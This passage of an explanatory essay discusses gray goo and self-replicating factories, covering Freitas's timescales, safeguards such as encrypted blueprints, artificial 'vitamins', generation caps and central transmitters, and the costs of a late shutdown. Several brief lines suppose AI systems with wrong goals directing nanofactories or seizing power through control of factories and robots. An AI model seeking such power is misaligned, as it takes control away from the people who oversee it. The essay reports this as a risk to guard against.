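| 92 °C, when water boils | 12 days | 2 days |

The durations Freitas gives look about five times too long. They correspond to 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram of living matter, but by his own figures less than a quarter of that matter could become replicators, and burning the entire biosphere would release only about a fifth of the heat he assumes. The last column corrects for this.

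Even four months would give people time to notice and respond, if they had prepared. Freitas recommends watching the Earth's surface with infrared satellites and developing defences in advance. Some of his other cases leave less time. Replicators that floated in the air and lived on sunlight and carbon dioxide could go from blocking 1 percent of sunlight to blocking nearly all of it in about three and a half hours. Dust monitors might detect them earlier, and such replicators would be very difficult to design because they would have to consist almost entirely of four elements.

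Freitas proposed defending against this dust with a fleet of tiny robots that can't replicate, released from a million sites to sweep the air with nets. The computer scientist Bill Joy thought a defensive shield against replicators was "so outlandishly dangerous" that nobody would try to use one.

### Why gray goo is unlikely to start by accident

According to the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Freitas and Merkle quote, gray goo would need five abilities in one tiny package. It would have to move around, protect itself from chemicals and ultraviolet light, carry and read its own blueprint, break down whatever it found into simple ingredients, and build copies of itself from them. Freitas thinks such a machine could come only from a long, deliberate effort or from experiments meant to create artificial life.

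In 2004 Drexler said he wished he had never used the term "gray goo", which had drawn attention away from more realistic dangers. That year he and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that useful manufacturing doesn't need free-living replicators. A nanofactory could use tiny machines that stayed in place and worked only while plugged in. It wouldn't need to move, feed itself outdoors or evolve. The Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* likewise calls self-replication a poor test of how risky a machine is.

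This is a good answer to the fear of escape, but it doesn't address the other two dangers. Nanofactories that build more nanofactories on request are still an exponentiator if machines do all the work, even if the nanofactories couldn't survive outdoors. The requests might come from an AI with the wrong goal or from companies with no human staff.

Harmful mutation is also much less likely in machines than in organisms. Freitas and Merkle helped write guidelines, finished in 2000, under which designers should encrypt each machine's blueprint so that any copying error scrambles it and the faulty copy doesn't work.

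The safeguards themselves could fail, and the chance of that rises with the number of copies. If each copy goes through three independent checks, and each check fails once in a million copies, all three fail together once in 10¹⁸ copies. That would almost certainly never happen among a million factories, but gray goo that consumed the biosphere would involve nearly 10³³ replicators, so it would happen hundreds of trillions of times. Most of those failures would do no harm, because the blueprint would also have to contain an error that happened to help the machine spread.

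Someone could still build gray goo on purpose. It would have almost no commercial or military value, but the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology worries about blackmailers and about hobbyists like those who release computer viruses. Freitas therefore called for a ban on machines that forage and copy themselves in the wild, and Phoenix and Drexler also wanted to prohibit them. Freitas and Merkle oppose a ban on all molecular manufacturing because they expect it would fail and would stop responsible groups from developing defences.

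### What it costs to act late

Large factories are much easier to find than microscopic replicators. The thin panels in Binder's design would need to cover about 25 square kilometres of sunny land to supply one gigawatt, and satellites could photograph them. Mines and smelters are just as hard to hide. But everyone can see the production web grow, and people still fail to agree on when to stop it.

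Disagreement does far more harm when the system is an exponentiator. The table shows how much larger the system becomes if people take five years to decide.

| Doubling time | Size after five years |
|---|---|
| Eight years, as for industrial robots at their present growth rate | 1.5 times |
| Two years | 5.7 times |
| One year | 32 times |
| Six months | 1,024 times |

Delay can also make the job impossible. Suppose crews can dismantle 100 factories a year, and the factories double in number every year if left alone. If there are 100 factories when the crews start, they finish in about 1.7 years. If they start a year later, there are 200, and the factories build new ones faster than the crews can remove them. The crews can succeed only if they start when there are fewer than about 144 factories, because at that number the factories build new ones at a rate of 100 a year.

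Freitas gives a similar rule for defensive robots. If a defender can disable a replicator in a tenth of the time the replicator takes to copy itself, one tonne of defenders can keep ten tonnes of replicators from increasing. Each time the replicators double, twice as many defenders are needed.

A reliable off switch would stop 32 factories as easily as one. But using it could still do enormous damage if people had come to depend on what the factories produced. In Critch and Russell's best case, shutting down the production web leads to decades of economic disruption, hardship and possibly famine. A shutdown before people had closed the old farms and factories would do much less harm.

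Forethought argues that faster industrial growth would let AI systems that set out to seize power try sooner, because many of the ways they might do so involve controlling new factories, robots and other physical equipment.

### Limits built into the machines

Designers could limit how far mistakes spread, for example by making replicators depend on an artificial "vitamin", a part or fuel that doesn't exist in nature. The machines could then copy themselves only where people deliver the vitamin. But their growth would stop being exponential once the supply fell behind, as it does for a factory that imports some of its parts.

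An automated plant could make ever more of the vitamin, which would let exponential growth continue. People would then have to keep control of that one plant, which should be easier than controlling the whole economy.

Another method is to leave the blueprint out of the machines and send them instructions from a central transmitter. This need not slow growth much, since one signal can direct any number of identical machines. Freitas and Merkle describe a system in which tiny robotic arms on two facing surfaces make more arms, doubling in number until they cover both surfaces. The arms get their parts, power and control signals from outside, so cutting off any of these stops them. But central control offers no protection if the wrong person or AI controls the transmitter, because every machine would follow its bad instructions.

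A cap on generations, like the one Darbro and von Tiesenhausen considered, ends growth unless people authorise a new start. If each machine may make only a few copies, growth is also slower from the beginning. A cap also has to cover the number of seeds, or the system could end up like the factories in "Autofac", which were limited individually but not as a network.

Giving each factory an expiry date would barely slow growth if the factory made several copies of itself before shutting down. For expiry dates to stop growth, every descendant would have to inherit the same final date.

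Even a limit that slows growth only slightly puts whoever adopts it at a disadvantage against a competitor that doesn't. Suppose safety inspections raise a country's doubling time from 12 months to 13. After ten years, it has about 600 factories for every one it started with, while a rival that skipped the inspections has 1,024.
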